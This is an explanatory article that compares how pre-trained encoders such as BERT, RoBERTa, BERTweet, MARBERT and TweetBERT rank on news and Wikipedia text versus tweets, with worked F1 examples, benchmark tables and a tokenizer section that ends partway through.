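# Domain shift in language model evaluation: why rankings of pre-trained encoders change between news, Wikipedia and social media text

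## Encoders, text domains and what counts as a ranking change

An encoder is a language model that turns a text into vectors, lists of numbers that a small added program can use to label the text or find similar ones. Spam filters, search engines and tools that find people's names in news stories can all use encoders. The models behind chatbots write text word by word, basing each word only on those before it. An encoder uses the words on both sides, which suits it to analyzing existing text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known encoder, BERT, at Google. Researchers rank BERT and the many encoders that followed by their scores on shared test sets. The rankings depend on the kind of text in the tests, so an encoder that leads on news and Wikipedia can fall behind others on tweets.

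Encoders are still widely used alongside chatbots, mostly because they are cheap to run. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) introduced the encoder ModernBERT in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, and noted that encoders built for search made up over half of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public model repository. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *MMBERT*, extended the same design to more than 1,800 languages. On languages with little training text, their model classified about as well as the far larger o3 from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a new encoder for Turkish, trained from scratch. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, list running searches for chatbots and filtering chatbots' training data among the current uses of encoders. Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ModernELECTRA*, built a 31-million-parameter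 encoder, reasoning that such a model has to run on every document and every query, often on modest hardware.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Developers build an encoder in two stages. The first, pre-training, needs only raw text. A training program hides some of the words, the model predicts them from the surrounding words, and the program adjusts the model to give the correct words a higher probability. For BERT, the program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random. It replaces 80% of those with a marker for a hidden word, swaps 10% for a random token and leaves 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues chose this mixture because the marker never appears in the texts that the model later has to label. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and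 a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. A model trained to lower this penalty on Wikipedia articles learns how Wikipedia's editors spell and phrase things, while one trained on tweets learns that "ur" often takes the place of "your".

Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task, such as tweets that people have marked as positive or negative. The developer adds an output layer that converts the encoder's vector for the text into a probability for each label, and training then changes the whole model. Other tasks use different output layers. Antoun, Baly and Hajj (2020) describe two for their Arabic encoder in *AraBERT*. One labels each word separately to find names, and the other predicts where the answer to a question about a passage starts and ends.

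Pre-training an encoder takes far longer than fine-tuning it. Devlin and colleagues report that the fine-tuning for any result in their paper takes an hour or less on one of Google's cloud training machines. Abdul-Mageed, Elmadany and Nagoudi (2021), in *ARBERT & MARBERT*, needed about 40 days on the same kind of machine to pre-train MARBERT, an encoder for Arabic tweets. Most people therefore download a pre-trained encoder and fine-tune it themselves, and a published ranking is the obvious guide to which one to download.

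### From scores to a ranking

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of texts that a model labels correctly. It flatters models when one label is rare, so many papers report F1 instead. Suppose 20 tweets out of 100 are offensive. A model flags 16 tweets, and 12 of those really are offensive. Its precision, the share of flagged tweets that deserved the flag, is 12/16, or 75%. Its recall, the share of offensive tweets that it caught, is 12/20, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

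F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 75 × 60 / 135 = 66.7

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot score well by flagging everything. Doing so here would give a precision of 20, a recall of 100 and an F1 of 33.3.

Macro-averaging computes F1 for each label and then takes the plain average, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The same model called 84 tweets inoffensive and was right about 76 of them, which gives that label an F1 of 92.7. Its macro-averaged F1 is 79.7, although its accuracy is 88. A model that called every tweet inoffensive would have an accuracy of 80 and a macro-averaged F1 of 44.4. Papers also differ in which labels they average over. For irony detection, *BERTweet* (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2020) reports the F1 of only one label.

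A benchmark is a set of such tests with a rule for combining the scores. The usual one for English encoders is GLUE, which has nine datasets. Developers fine-tune each model on each dataset, average the results and rank the models by the average. In the table that Devlin and colleagues published, the average combines accuracies, two F1 scores and a correlation. It leaves out one of the nine datasets as problematic and counts another twice because that dataset has two test sets. For a larger Arabic equivalent, Abdul-Mageed and colleagues grouped 42 datasets into six clusters of tasks and combined the results into one overall score.

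None of GLUE's nine datasets consists of tweets, which was typical of encoder tests in BERT's early years. In *What the [MASK]?*, Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2020) surveyed 30 encoders for 18 languages and found that news was the most common source of test data.

### News, Wikipedia and tweets

News and Wikipedia are formal, edited text with standard spelling. Social media text is short, and most of it is neither edited nor spelled in a standard way. Nguyen and colleagues trained only on tweets of 10 to 64 words and punctuation marks, whereas Devlin and colleagues thought it critical to train BERT on whole documents, which contain long continuous passages. Tweets are also full of abbreviations, typing errors and hashtags, and Abdul-Mageed and colleagues also mention emoticons, newly coined words and playfully repeated letters. Eisenstein (2013), in *What to do about bad language on the internet*,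 quotes the comedian Sarah Silverman: "Ya ur website suxx bro".

Eisenstein found little support for the idea that such spellings come from ignorance or from Twitter's length limit, which was then 140 characters. Earlier research had shown no significant difference in literacy between people who used non-standard words in text messages and people who did not. In a sample of a million English tweets, those containing "ur" averaged 82 characters and those containing "your" averaged 85, so the short form was not concentrated in tweets close to the limit. Writers often choose these forms to show attitude or belonging. Much of the odd spelling therefore carries information, which an encoder loses if its training data did not include those forms.

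Researchers call news, Wikipedia and tweets different domains, but the word is loosely defined. Plank (2016) calls it overloaded in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*. A later survey, *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (2020), notes that it may refer to topic, style, genre or linguistic register. Texts can easily share one of these properties and differ in others. A newspaper's match report and a fan's tweet about the same match share a topic and little else, while the newspaper's own tweet shares a platform with the fan's tweet and a style with the report. *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024) treats genre and topic as separate properties. Because such judgements are subjective, its dataset keeps every annotator's label for a text instead of merging them into one.

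Plank instead treats every dataset as a sample from a space of language varieties. The texts X and their labels Y come from a distribution P(X, Y | V), where V stands for hidden factors such as language, topic, genre and the writer's age. Nobody knows the full list of factors, and a domain is a fuzzy region of the space. In Plank's figures, 28% of the words in one collection of tweets were missing from a training set of *Wall Street Journal* articles, about the same as for a collection of emails. In another collection of tweets, 52% were missing. A result on one sample of tweets may therefore not hold for another.

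Researchers also tend to test each task on a particular kind of text. Nozza and colleagues found that they mostly used tweets for sentiment analysis and offensive language detection, and news for tasks such as named entity recognition. An encoder that scores lower on tweets than on news may therefore be worse at sentiment analysis than at named entity recognition.

### What text the main encoders come from

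Domain shift is a difference between the text that a model was trained on and the text that it is tested on. An encoder has two kinds of training text, one for each stage, so the shift can enter at either. The pre-training text of six widely used encoders runs from purely formal to purely social:

| Encoder | Language | Pre-training text | Amount | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | English | Books and Wikipedia | 3.3 billion words | Devlin and colleagues |
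| RoBERTa (2019) | English | BERT's text plus news, web pages and story-like web text | over 160 GB | Liu and colleagues |
| BERTweet (2020) | English | 850 million tweets | 16 billion word tokens, 80 GB | Nguyen and colleagues |
| AraBERT (2020) | Arabic | Wikipedia and news | 70 million sentences, about 24 GB | Antoun and colleagues |
| MARBERT (2021) | Arabic | 1 billion tweets | 15.6 billion tokens, 128 GB | Abdul-Mageed and colleagues |
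| ModernBERT (2024) | Mainly English | Web documents, code and scientific papers | 2 trillion tokens | Warner and colleagues |

The training data for *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) included web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, but not the posts themselves. Its largest single source was news, at 76 GB. The newer encoders are trained on far more text, but that does not make them social media models. About 90% of the tokens in the main training stage of Marone and colleagues' model came from web crawls, and about 1% came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the only source they class as social. Web crawls do include some informal writing, but a table like this one does not show how much.

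AraBERT and MARBERT form an imperfect natural experiment on the effect of training text. They share a language and have nearly the same architecture, but were trained on very different kinds of text. MARBERT also had about six times as many tokens and a larger vocabulary.

### A fall in scores and a ranking reversal

Scores usually fall when a model leaves the domain of its training data. Eisenstein cites a name-finding program, trained on news, whose F1 dropped from 86 on news to 44 on tweets. Because this result covers only one program, it can't be used to tell whether rankings change. If every competitor also lost 42 points, the news ranking would still hold for tweets. A ranking reversal occurs when model A scores above model B in one domain and below it in another, which can happen even if no score falls.

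In Plank's experiments, which predate BERT, the size of the accuracy drop had little to do with whether the ranking changed. Plank trained three part-of-speech taggers (programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on) on *Wall Street Journal* text and tested them on other kinds of text. On the collection of tweets with 52% unfamiliar words, all three lost about 31 points of accuracy and kept their order. On the milder collection they lost only five or six points, but the best two changed places. The gap between those two was 0.2 points, small enough that chance could explain the swap.

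The task must also stay the same for a reversal to show an effect of domain. Shtopko and colleagues note that DeBERTaV3, one of the strongest encoders at classification, does far worse than BERT at search. That ranking changes with the task, whatever the domain of the text.

Researchers look for ranking reversals with two test designs, whose results mean different things. In a within-domain test, they fine-tune every model on tweets and test it on other tweets, then do the same with news and compare the two rankings. Nguyen et al. and Abdul-Mageed et al. tested their tweet encoders this way on social media datasets. Fine-tuning lets each model adjust to the domain, so the remaining shift is between the pre-training text and the task. Raw scores for news and tweets are hard to compare because the datasets differ in size, labels and difficulty, but the rankings can be compared because every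 model is tested on the same examples within each dataset. This design suits someone who has labelled tweets and wants to know which encoder to start from.

In a cross-domain test, researchers fine-tune the models in one domain and test them in another, as Plank did with the taggers. This suits researchers who have labelled news articles but no labelled tweets, which is common because labelling is expensive. A model may do badly on tweets because its pre-training text contained no slang, or because fine-tuning tied it to habits of news writing that tweets do not share, and the score alone does not distinguish these causes. Both domains also need the same label set, which rules out many pairs of existing datasets.

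The choice of design can by itself reverse a ranking. Warner and colleagues tested encoders on search over long documents, first after fine-tuning them only on short passages and again after further fine-tuning on long documents like those in the test. They scored each model on a 100-point scale that measures how well it places relevant documents near the top of its results. After the short passages, NomicBERT, an encoder designed for long texts, beat BERT by 26.7 to 23.9. After the extra fine-tuning, BERT won by 32.2 to 30.3. The shift here was mainly in length, and the test documents were the same both times, so anyone who reports a reversal has to state which design produced it.

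## Evidence that rankings reverse between formal text and social media

The studies in this section all use the within-domain design, which can reveal a reversal only if a study tests the same encoders on both formal and social media datasets. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues did this for Arabic, and Qudar and Mago (2020) did it for English in *TweetBERT*. Most of the studies use only one kind of text, nearly always social media. They can show that an encoder pre-trained on tweets does best on tweets, but the same encoder might also have done best on news.

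### Six encoders on Arabic news and tweets

Abdul-Mageed and colleagues fine-tuned the same six encoders on each of their 42 datasets. The sharpest contrast is between AraBERT, pre-trained on Wikipedia and news, and MARBERT, pre-trained on tweets. The researchers also built ARBERT, pre-trained on books, news, Wikipedia and a large web crawl, almost all of it in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. The other three encoders are multilingual. mBERT is a version of BERT pre-trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. XLM-R, which comes in Base and Large sizes, is RoBERTa's multilingual counterpart and was pre-trained on web pages. XLM-R Large has about 550 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than three times as many as MARBERT.

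The researchers trained all six models for 25 passes over the training data and kept the version of each that scored best on a development split, a part of the dataset reserved for such decisions.

The named entity recognition results are the best evidence, because the task stays the same while the text changes. The encoder marks the names of people, places and organizations, and is scored by F1. ANERcorp is a news collection and ACE 2003 is newswire. Ranks are in brackets.

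| Encoder | Pre-training text | ANERcorp (news) | ACE 2003 (newswire) | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large | Web pages, 100 languages | 89.94 (1) | 90.62 (1) | 54.44 (3) |
| AraBERT | Wikipedia and news | 89.13 (2) | 88.09 (3) | 41.26 (5) |
| XLM-R Base | Web pages, 100 languages | 87.24 (3) | 87.24 (5) | 49.16 (4) |
| mBERT | Wikipedia, 104 languages | 86.78 (4) | 81.40 (6) | 36.83 (6) |
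| ARBERT | Books, news, Wikipedia, web | 84.38 (5) | 90.09 (2) | 59.17 (2) |
| MARBERT | Tweets | 80.64 (6) | 87.76 (4) | 66.67 (1) |

MARBERT ranks last on ANERcorp, a news collection, and first on Twitter. AraBERT scores 8.5 points higher than MARBERT on ANERcorp but 25.4 points lower on Twitter. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.33, on a scale from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones.

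The gap is smaller in the newswire column, where MARBERT is fourth, only 0.3 points behind AraBERT. The test split has about 3,000 tokens, against nearly 30,000 for ANERcorp, so a few names could change the order. On two further news datasets, MARBERT was last (ACE 2004 newswire, 85.02) and fifth (ACE 2003 broadcast news, 79.05). The only encoder below it on broadcast news was XLM-R Base with 53.97, which looks like a failed training run, since it scored 87 or more on the other three news datasets. AraBERT beat MARBERT on all four news datasets but scored lower on the Twitter dataset.

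The best system before these encoders combined older kinds of neural network and processed words partly letter by letter. It scored 88.77 on ANERcorp, a news dataset, where XLM-R Large and AraBERT both beat it. On Twitter it scored 65.34, and only MARBERT did better. Replacing it with AraBERT because of the news results would have lowered the score on tweets by 24 points.

ARBERT learned mostly from formal text, as AraBERT did, yet it came fifth on ANERcorp and second on Twitter, where it scored 18 points above AraBERT. ARBERT and MARBERT come from the same laboratory. Both have a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, compared with about 60,000 for Arabic in AraBERT, and both were pre-trained on passages of at most 128 tokens. The four encoders from other laboratories keep almost the same order on both datasets, with only AraBERT and XLM-R Base changing places. Most of the reversal therefore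 comes from ARBERT and MARBERT moving from the bottom to the top, and pre-training on tweets can explain only MARBERT's rise.

Results on the development split of the Twitter dataset cast more doubt on the reversal. XLM-R Large led there with 77.70, and MARBERT came fifth of six with 67.39, behind AraBERT's 73.61. That is close to the news ranking. On the test split, AraBERT dropped to 41.26 and XLM-R Large to 54.44, while MARBERT's score barely changed. The test split is more than three times as large, so its scores are more reliable. The researchers also chose each encoder's best training pass on the development split, which inflates the scores there. Neither fact explains AraBERT's fall of 32 points. The test tweets probably differ from the rest in subject, date or dialect. If so, MARBERT's advantage is on tweets unlike those used in fine-tuning, and the formal-text encoders do well when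 the tweets are similar.

In the rest of the Arabic benchmark, both the task and the type of text change. Eight of its tests, which Abdul-Mageed and colleagues call social meaning tasks, involve predicting a tweet's intention or something about its writer. Five others involve classifying news by topic. The table gives F1 for four of the six encoders.

| Task | Text | AraBERT | ARBERT | XLM-R Large | MARBERT |
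|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of writer | Tweets | 57.72 | 58.95 | 53.60 | 62.27 |
| Gender of writer | Tweets | 67.75 | 69.86 | 71.14 | 72.62 |
| Emotion | Tweets | 65.68 | 67.73 | 74.89 | 75.83 |
| Irony | Tweets | 83.01 | 85.59 | 82.52 | 85.33 |
| Sarcasm | Tweets | 72.23 | 75.04 | 69.23 | 76.30 |
| Dangerous speech | Tweets | 64.37 | 63.21 | 65.01 | 67.53 |
| Hate speech | Tweets | 78.89 | 83.02 | 79.31 | 84.79 |
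| Offensive language | Tweets | 86.57 | 90.38 | 88.28 | 92.41 |
| Topic, Arabic News Text | Article text | 88.17 | 86.87 | 86.72 | 85.27 |
| Topic, Arabic News Text | Titles only | 81.03 | 81.70 | 81.25 | 81.19 |
| Topic, Arabic News Text | Titles and text | 87.22 | 87.21 | 86.96 | 85.60 |
| Topic, Khaleej | Gulf websites | 93.83 | 94.53 | 93.56 | 93.63 |
| Topic, OSAC | News articles | 97.03 | 97.50 | 98.20 | 97.23 |

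MARBERT is the best of the six models on seven of the eight tweet tasks. On the eighth, irony, it trails the best model by 0.26 points, which is about one tweet in a test set of 404. The irony dataset also had no development split, so the researchers used the test tweets to pick the best training pass. MARBERT beats AraBERT on all eight tasks, by an average of 5.1 points.

The order changes on news topics, though by much less. AraBERT leads MARBERT by 2.9 points on article text and by 1.6 on titles with text. On titles alone MARBERT is 0.2 points ahead, so AraBERT's advantage on this collection seems to depend on full-length articles. The two are also within 0.2 points of each other on Khaleej and OSAC. Without repeated runs to measure how much scores vary by chance, gaps that small don't show which model is better.

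AWATIF, a formal sentiment dataset drawn from newswire, Wikipedia and web forums, is an exception, with MARBERT scoring 72.50 and AraBERT 66.50. It has only 284 test items, but the result suggests that a model that does better on tweets does not necessarily do worse on formal text. MARBERT still did poorly on question answering and came fourth in the benchmark's overall score.

### English tweets

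BERTweet is the standard example of an English encoder made for tweets. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with RoBERTa and XLM-R on seven datasets of tweets, some of them for part-of-speech tagging, and averaged every score over five fine-tuning runs with different random seeds. BERTweet has the same architecture as the Base versions of RoBERTa and XLM-R. Nguyen and colleagues also included the much bigger Large versions, but noted that this comparison was unfair to BERTweet.

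| Test on tweets | Score | BERTweet | RoBERTa Base | XLM-R Base | RoBERTa Large | XLM-R Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, Ritter11 | Accuracy | 90.1 | 88.7 | 90.4 | 91.7 | 92.6 |
| Tagging, ARK | Accuracy | 94.1 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 93.7 | 94.2 |
| Tagging, Tweebank | Accuracy | 95.2 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Entities, WNUT 2016 | F1 | 52.1 | 49.7 | 49.9 | 55.4 | 55.8 |
| Entities, WNUT 2017 | F1 | 56.5 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
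| Sentiment | Average recall | 73.2 | 71.6 | 70.3 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| Irony | F1, ironic label | 74.6 | 71.0 | 66.6 | 73.2 | 70.8 |

BERTweet beat RoBERTa Base on all seven tests, by 1.4 to 4.3 points, although RoBERTa was pre-trained on twice as much text. This is good evidence that the kind of pre-training text matters when models have the same size and design.

How BERTweet compares with RoBERTa Large and XLM-R Large depends on the task. It beat both on sentiment and irony but lost to both on named-entity recognition, by more than three points on the 2016 set and about half a point on the 2017 set. On part-of-speech tagging, XLM-R Large beat BERTweet on all three datasets. RoBERTa Large did so only on Ritter11, although Nguyen and colleagues write that both large models tag better than BERTweet. On these figures, a developer with enough computing power who wanted to find names in tweets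 would have done better with a larger general encoder.

BERTweet's advantage over RoBERTa Base, a general encoder of similar size, also looks less uniform in another laboratory's tests. In *RoBERTuito*, a paper mainly about a Spanish encoder, Pérez, Furman and colleagues (2021) ran both models ten times on three sets of English tweets. BERTweet led on hate speech by 55.3 to 45.8 in macro-averaged F1. It led by only 70.3 to 69.5 on the same 2017 sentiment task that Nguyen and colleagues had used, and RoBERTa led on emotion by 46.3 to 42.8.

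None of these tests compares BERTweet with RoBERTa on news or Wikipedia text. RoBERTa was pre-trained on news, so it is reasonable to guess that it does better there, but the results on tweets cannot confirm this.

### TweetBERT on both kinds of English text

Qudar and Mago tested both formal text and social media, comparing seven encoders on 31 datasets, including 11 that they call general and four of tweets. The general datasets are the GLUE tests and some harder tests of question answering and common sense. Their own two models are existing encoders pre-trained further on tweets. TweetBERT v1 starts from BERT and adds 140 million tweets. TweetBERT v2 starts from ALBERT, a variant of BERT that saves memory by reusing the same parameters in several layers, and adds 540 million.

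Qudar and Mago concluded that RoBERTa is the best encoder overall on general text. They reached this by computing, for each dataset, how much TweetBERT gains on a rival, and then adding up the gains:

gain = 100 × (TweetBERT's accuracy − rival's accuracy) / (100 − rival's accuracy)

The gain is the share of the other model's errors that TweetBERT removes. (The paper's printed formula reverses the subtraction, but its tables follow this definition.) On a set of tweets about airlines, BERT had an accuracy of 85.2% and TweetBERT v2 had 92.99%. TweetBERT v2 therefore removes 7.79 of BERT's 14.8 points of error, a gain of 52.6%.

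The percentage of a rival's errors that a model removes is a sensible measure for a single dataset, but summing it over datasets is a poor way to rank encoders. A gain can never exceed 100%, because no model can remove more errors than the rival makes, but a loss has no limit. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about Wikipedia passages, RoBERTa had an accuracy of 94.63 and TweetBERT v1 had 69.84. Because RoBERTa made so few errors, TweetBERT v1's shortfall counts as a loss of 462%, more than half of RoBERTa's total of −888. A more negative total means that the rival beats TweetBERT by more, so RoBERTa ranks ahead of ALBERT, whose total is −835. Without SQuAD, the totals are −427 for RoBERTa and −730 for ALBERT, which puts ALBERT ahead. Removing SQuAD also reverses their order in the totals measured against TweetBERT v2.

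ALBERT also has the top score on six of the 11 general datasets, while RoBERTa has it on two. Plain averages of the published scores give a steadier picture:

| Encoder | Average of 11 general datasets | Average of 4 tweet datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 89.1 | 82.4 |
| RoBERTa | 88.9 | 82.0 |
| TweetBERT v2 | 87.3 | 89.2 |
| TweetBERT v1 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| BERT | 80.4 | 80.4 |

ALBERT and RoBERTa both score higher than TweetBERT v2 on general text, but 4 to 10 points lower than it on all four tweet datasets. ALBERT and RoBERTa are effectively tied on general text, whether their scores are summed or averaged, but the reversal holds whichever ranks first.

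The comparison between ALBERT and TweetBERT v2 is the most informative because TweetBERT v2 is ALBERT with further pre-training on tweets, though Qudar and Mago also changed the vocabulary. TweetBERT v2 scores lower than ALBERT on eight of the 11 general datasets and higher on all four tweet datasets. The ranking also reverses within sentiment analysis, where ALBERT is more accurate on sentences from movie reviews (96.99 vs. 94.38) but less accurate on airline tweets (87.08 vs. 92.99). This is the closest English parallel to the Arabic result for named entities, in which the ranking on a single task also reversed between two kinds of text.

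The study's comparison of formal text with tweets is limited because its general datasets include questions that users posted on Quora, where TweetBERT v2 also trailed ALBERT, by 88.83 to 92.25. Its tweet datasets cover only sentiment and classification, the tasks where BERTweet also did best. Without tagging or named entity tests on tweets, it cannot show whether a general encoder would have caught up on those tasks. Like the Arabic study, it reports one figure per encoder and dataset with no measure of spread, although its margins on tweets are wide.

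### Spanish and Vietnamese

RoBERTuito is roughly the Spanish equivalent of BERTweet. Pérez and colleagues pre-trained it on about 500 million tweets from some 432,000 users. They made three versions, one that keeps capital letters, one that converts text to lowercase, and one that also removes accents. They tested RoBERTuito against general Spanish encoders of similar size on hate speech, sentiment, emotion and irony. Each score is a macro-averaged F1 from ten runs.

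| Encoder | Average | Sentiment | Hate speech | Irony | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTuito, small letters | 69.9 | 70.7 | 80.1 | 73.6 | 55.1 |
| RoBERTuito, no accents | 69.6 | 70.2 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 54.3 |
| RoBERTuito, capitals kept | 68.2 | 70.1 | 79.0 | 71.9 | 51.9 |
| RoBERTa-BNE | 67.3 | 66.9 | 76.6 | 72.3 | 53.3 |
| BERTin | 66.7 | 66.5 | 76.7 | 71.6 | 51.8 |
| BETO, capitals kept | 66.5 | 66.5 | 76.8 | 70.6 | 52.1 |

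RoBERTa-BNE, which was trained on text from Spanish websites, is the strongest of the general encoders. The best version of RoBERTuito beats it on every task, by 3.8 points on sentiment and by 1.3 on irony. The gap may be smaller on irony because that dataset is the only one of the four that mixes tweets with news comments and forum posts, but the task itself could also be the reason.

Keeping or removing capital letters mattered about as much as the choice of pre-training text. The version of RoBERTuito that keeps capitals scored 1.7 points lower on average than the version without them, and it scored below RoBERTa-BNE on emotion and irony. If the study had built only that version, it would have reported a lead of less than one point. Pérez and colleagues had no Spanish news or Wikipedia tests, so their results show how the models rank on social media text but not on formal text.

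The Vietnamese evidence differs in that it includes no encoder made for social media. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022), in *SMTCE*, assembled a benchmark of four tasks: identifying emotions in social network comments, hate speech in such comments, constructive comments on news articles, and complaints in feedback on shopping sites. They tested four multilingual encoders and four Vietnamese encoders pre-trained on news or on news and Wikipedia. The score is again macro-averaged F1.

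| Encoder | Pre-training text | Emotion | Constructive comments | Complaints | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhoBERT | News and Wikipedia | 65.44 | 83.55 | 94.71 | 66.07 |
| viBERT4news | News | 64.65 | 84.15 | 94.72 | 66.43 |
| vELECTRA | News | 61.29 | 80.24 | 95.26 | 65.97 |
| viBERT | News | 60.68 | 81.27 | 94.53 | 65.06 |
| XLM-R Base | Web pages, 100 languages | 62.24 | 80.51 | 94.35 | 63.68 |

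The leading encoder differs from task to task, and the top two are within a point of each other on every task. An encoder pre-trained only on news comes first on three of the four tasks. This shows that formal pre-training text can be enough to produce the best available score on comments, but it is not evidence against specialized encoders, because the test included none. Preprocessing also had a large effect. When the researchers replaced emoji with Vietnamese words before the emotion test, PhoBERT gained 5.3 points, more than the gap between the best and worst Vietnamese encoders.

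PhoBERT outscored XLM-R Base on both formal text and social media, so this pair's ranking did not reverse. Nguyen and Nguyen (2020), in *PhoBERT*, report scores for both models on four standard Vietnamese tests outside social media. PhoBERT won by half a point on part-of-speech tagging, 1.6 points on named entity recognition, 2.3 on dependency parsing and 3.1 on natural language inference. Nguyen and Nguyen ran XLM-R themselves on the first three tests and took its inference score from the paper that introduced it. PhoBERT also won all four social media tasks, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. It won all eight tests even though XLM-R had been trained on about seven times as much Vietnamese text (137 GB against 20 GB). The formal and social media scores come from two papers with different tasks and settings, so the comparison is weaker than a single study of both domains would be, but consistent wins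 are less likely to occur by chance than a single reversal.

### Posts that mix two languages

Recent studies have tested encoders on posts that switch between languages, a severe test for social media models. For Spanish and English, the evidence is mixed. RoBERTuito was trained on some English because Pérez and colleagues chose users who had posted in Spanish but did not filter their tweets by language, and about 4% of the collection was English. On a public leaderboard for mixed Spanish and English text, RoBERTuito had the best sentiment score, 60.6. XLM-R Large led on named entities by 69.5 to 68.5, and the two tied on tagging at 97.2. XLM-R Large has about five times as many parameters, so RoBERTuito did well to come so close on named entities. BERTweet's results were similar, with a lead on sentiment and a slight deficit to a larger general model on named entities.

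Al Hussen and Shormani (2026), in *Domain-specific Pretraining Profile and Transformer Performance*, compared MARBERT and XLM-R on posts from X that mix Arabic and English. The task was to classify the purpose of an emoji in a post, using nine labels such as humour, sarcasm, prayer and pride. Three bilingual annotators labelled about 11,700 posts. MARBERT reached a macro-averaged F1 of 85 on the test posts, and XLM-R Base reached 52. The original English BERT, included as a baseline, reached at most 18 on the validation posts. Its vocabulary was not made for Arabic, so its tokenizer can replace Arabic words with a marker for unknown text.

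The 33-point gap is far larger than MARBERT's lead over XLM-R Base on any of the social meaning tasks above, and there are reasons to distrust its size. Al Hussen and Shormani used a single split of the data. They state that the test set has 1,848 posts, but the counts in their table of results by label add up to 262. Each validation accuracy they report also corresponds to a whole number of posts out of 262. In the same table, MARBERT's nine F1 scores average 95, not the headline 85. XLM-R's nine scores do average the headline 52, but its recall on the individual labels implies an accuracy of about 55%, not the reported 92%. MARBERT leads on all nine labels, so the finding that it did better is more credible than any particular margin. The study also included no formal text, so it cannot show whether XLM-R would have beaten MARBERT there.

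In Turkish, an encoder made for social media did not score highest on posts from a discussion site. Dogan, Nguyen-Le and Mendelsohn (2026), in *TurEngMix*, collected posts from the Turkish site Ekşi Sözlük in which writers attach Turkish endings to English words, such as "influencerlarımız" ("our influencers"). They labelled the language of each word and any named entities in 250 posts, then fine-tuned three encoders on 200 of them, with four random starting points. BERTurk is a general Turkish encoder, and TurkishBERTweet was made for Turkish social media text. The scores below are F1, and the first two columns are macro-averages with their standard deviations over the four runs.

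| Encoder | Language of each word | Type of entity | Entity or not | Words that mix languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk | 47.3 ± 3.6 | 17.6 ± 5.5 | 47 | 13 |
| XLM-R | 43.6 ± 1.4 | 7.7 ± 2.5 | 67 | 0 |
| TurkishBERTweet | 42.0 ± 1.8 | 8.2 ± 2.7 | 62 | 22 |

BERTurk ranks first of the three models on the overall language score and on entity types, but last on whether a word belongs to a name, where XLM-R ranks first. TurkishBERTweet ranks last on the overall language score, although Dogan and colleagues name it among the leaders in their text. It does best on words that mix the two languages, which are the reason for the benchmark, but the 250 posts contain only 189 such words. If these are spread evenly, the test posts contain about 17.

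The test set has just 25 posts, which alone would make the order unreliable. The macro-average makes it less reliable still, because some labels are very rare. The whole benchmark has four words from other languages, and all three encoders scored zero on that label. The site may also be a poor match for an encoder made for tweets, since what an encoder learns from one platform does not necessarily carry over to another. Dogan and colleagues drew on a collection whose posts average 88 words, and they chose topics where English is common, such as programming and streaming services.

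## How tokenizers handle misspelling, slang and emoji

Before an encoder processes a tweet, a tokenizer splits the text into units from a fixed vocabulary, and the encoder looks up a vector for each unit. Developers usually build the vocabulary from the pre-training text, so an encoder pre-trained on Wikipedia has a vocabulary suited to edited spelling. BERTweet and RoBERTa therefore differ in both their pre-training text and how they split a tweet, and some of the reversals above could come from the splitting alone. Experiments show that misspellings and emoji disrupt tokenization, but that repairing the input closes little of the gap between tweet encoders and general ones.

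### Building a vocabulary by merging

Neural translation systems of the mid-2010s typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and needed a separate dictionary for the rest. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, replaced whole words with subwords, which a system can combine into words absent from its training data. They built the subwords with byte-pair encoding, a data compression method that RoBERTa and BERTweet also use.

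The algorithm starts with single characters and a mark for the end of a word, written here as an underscore. It counts every pair of neighbouring units, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats. The paper's toy collection contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The letters e and s stand side by side in "newest" and "widest", so their count is 6 + 3 = 9. Two other pairs also reach 9, and the program takes the one that it counted first. Ten rounds give these units:

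| Round | Pair | Count | New unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + _ | 9 | est_ |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est_ | 6 | newest_ |
| 9 | low + _ | 5 | low_ |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Lowest" does not occur in the collection, but the tokenizer splits it sensibly into low and est_. A typing error can break up a word that would otherwise stay whole. "Newest" is a single unit, but the misspelling "newst" becomes new, s, t and _.

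The number of merges is the algorithm's only setting. RoBERTa's vocabulary has about 50,000 units, and the much newer ModernBERT's has 50,368, according to *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (2025).

### Splitting by the longest match

BERT uses a different method, WordPiece, with a vocabulary of about 30,000 units. The mark ## shows that a unit continues a word. The tokenizer takes the longest unit that matches the start of a word, then does the same with what remains until it reaches the end.

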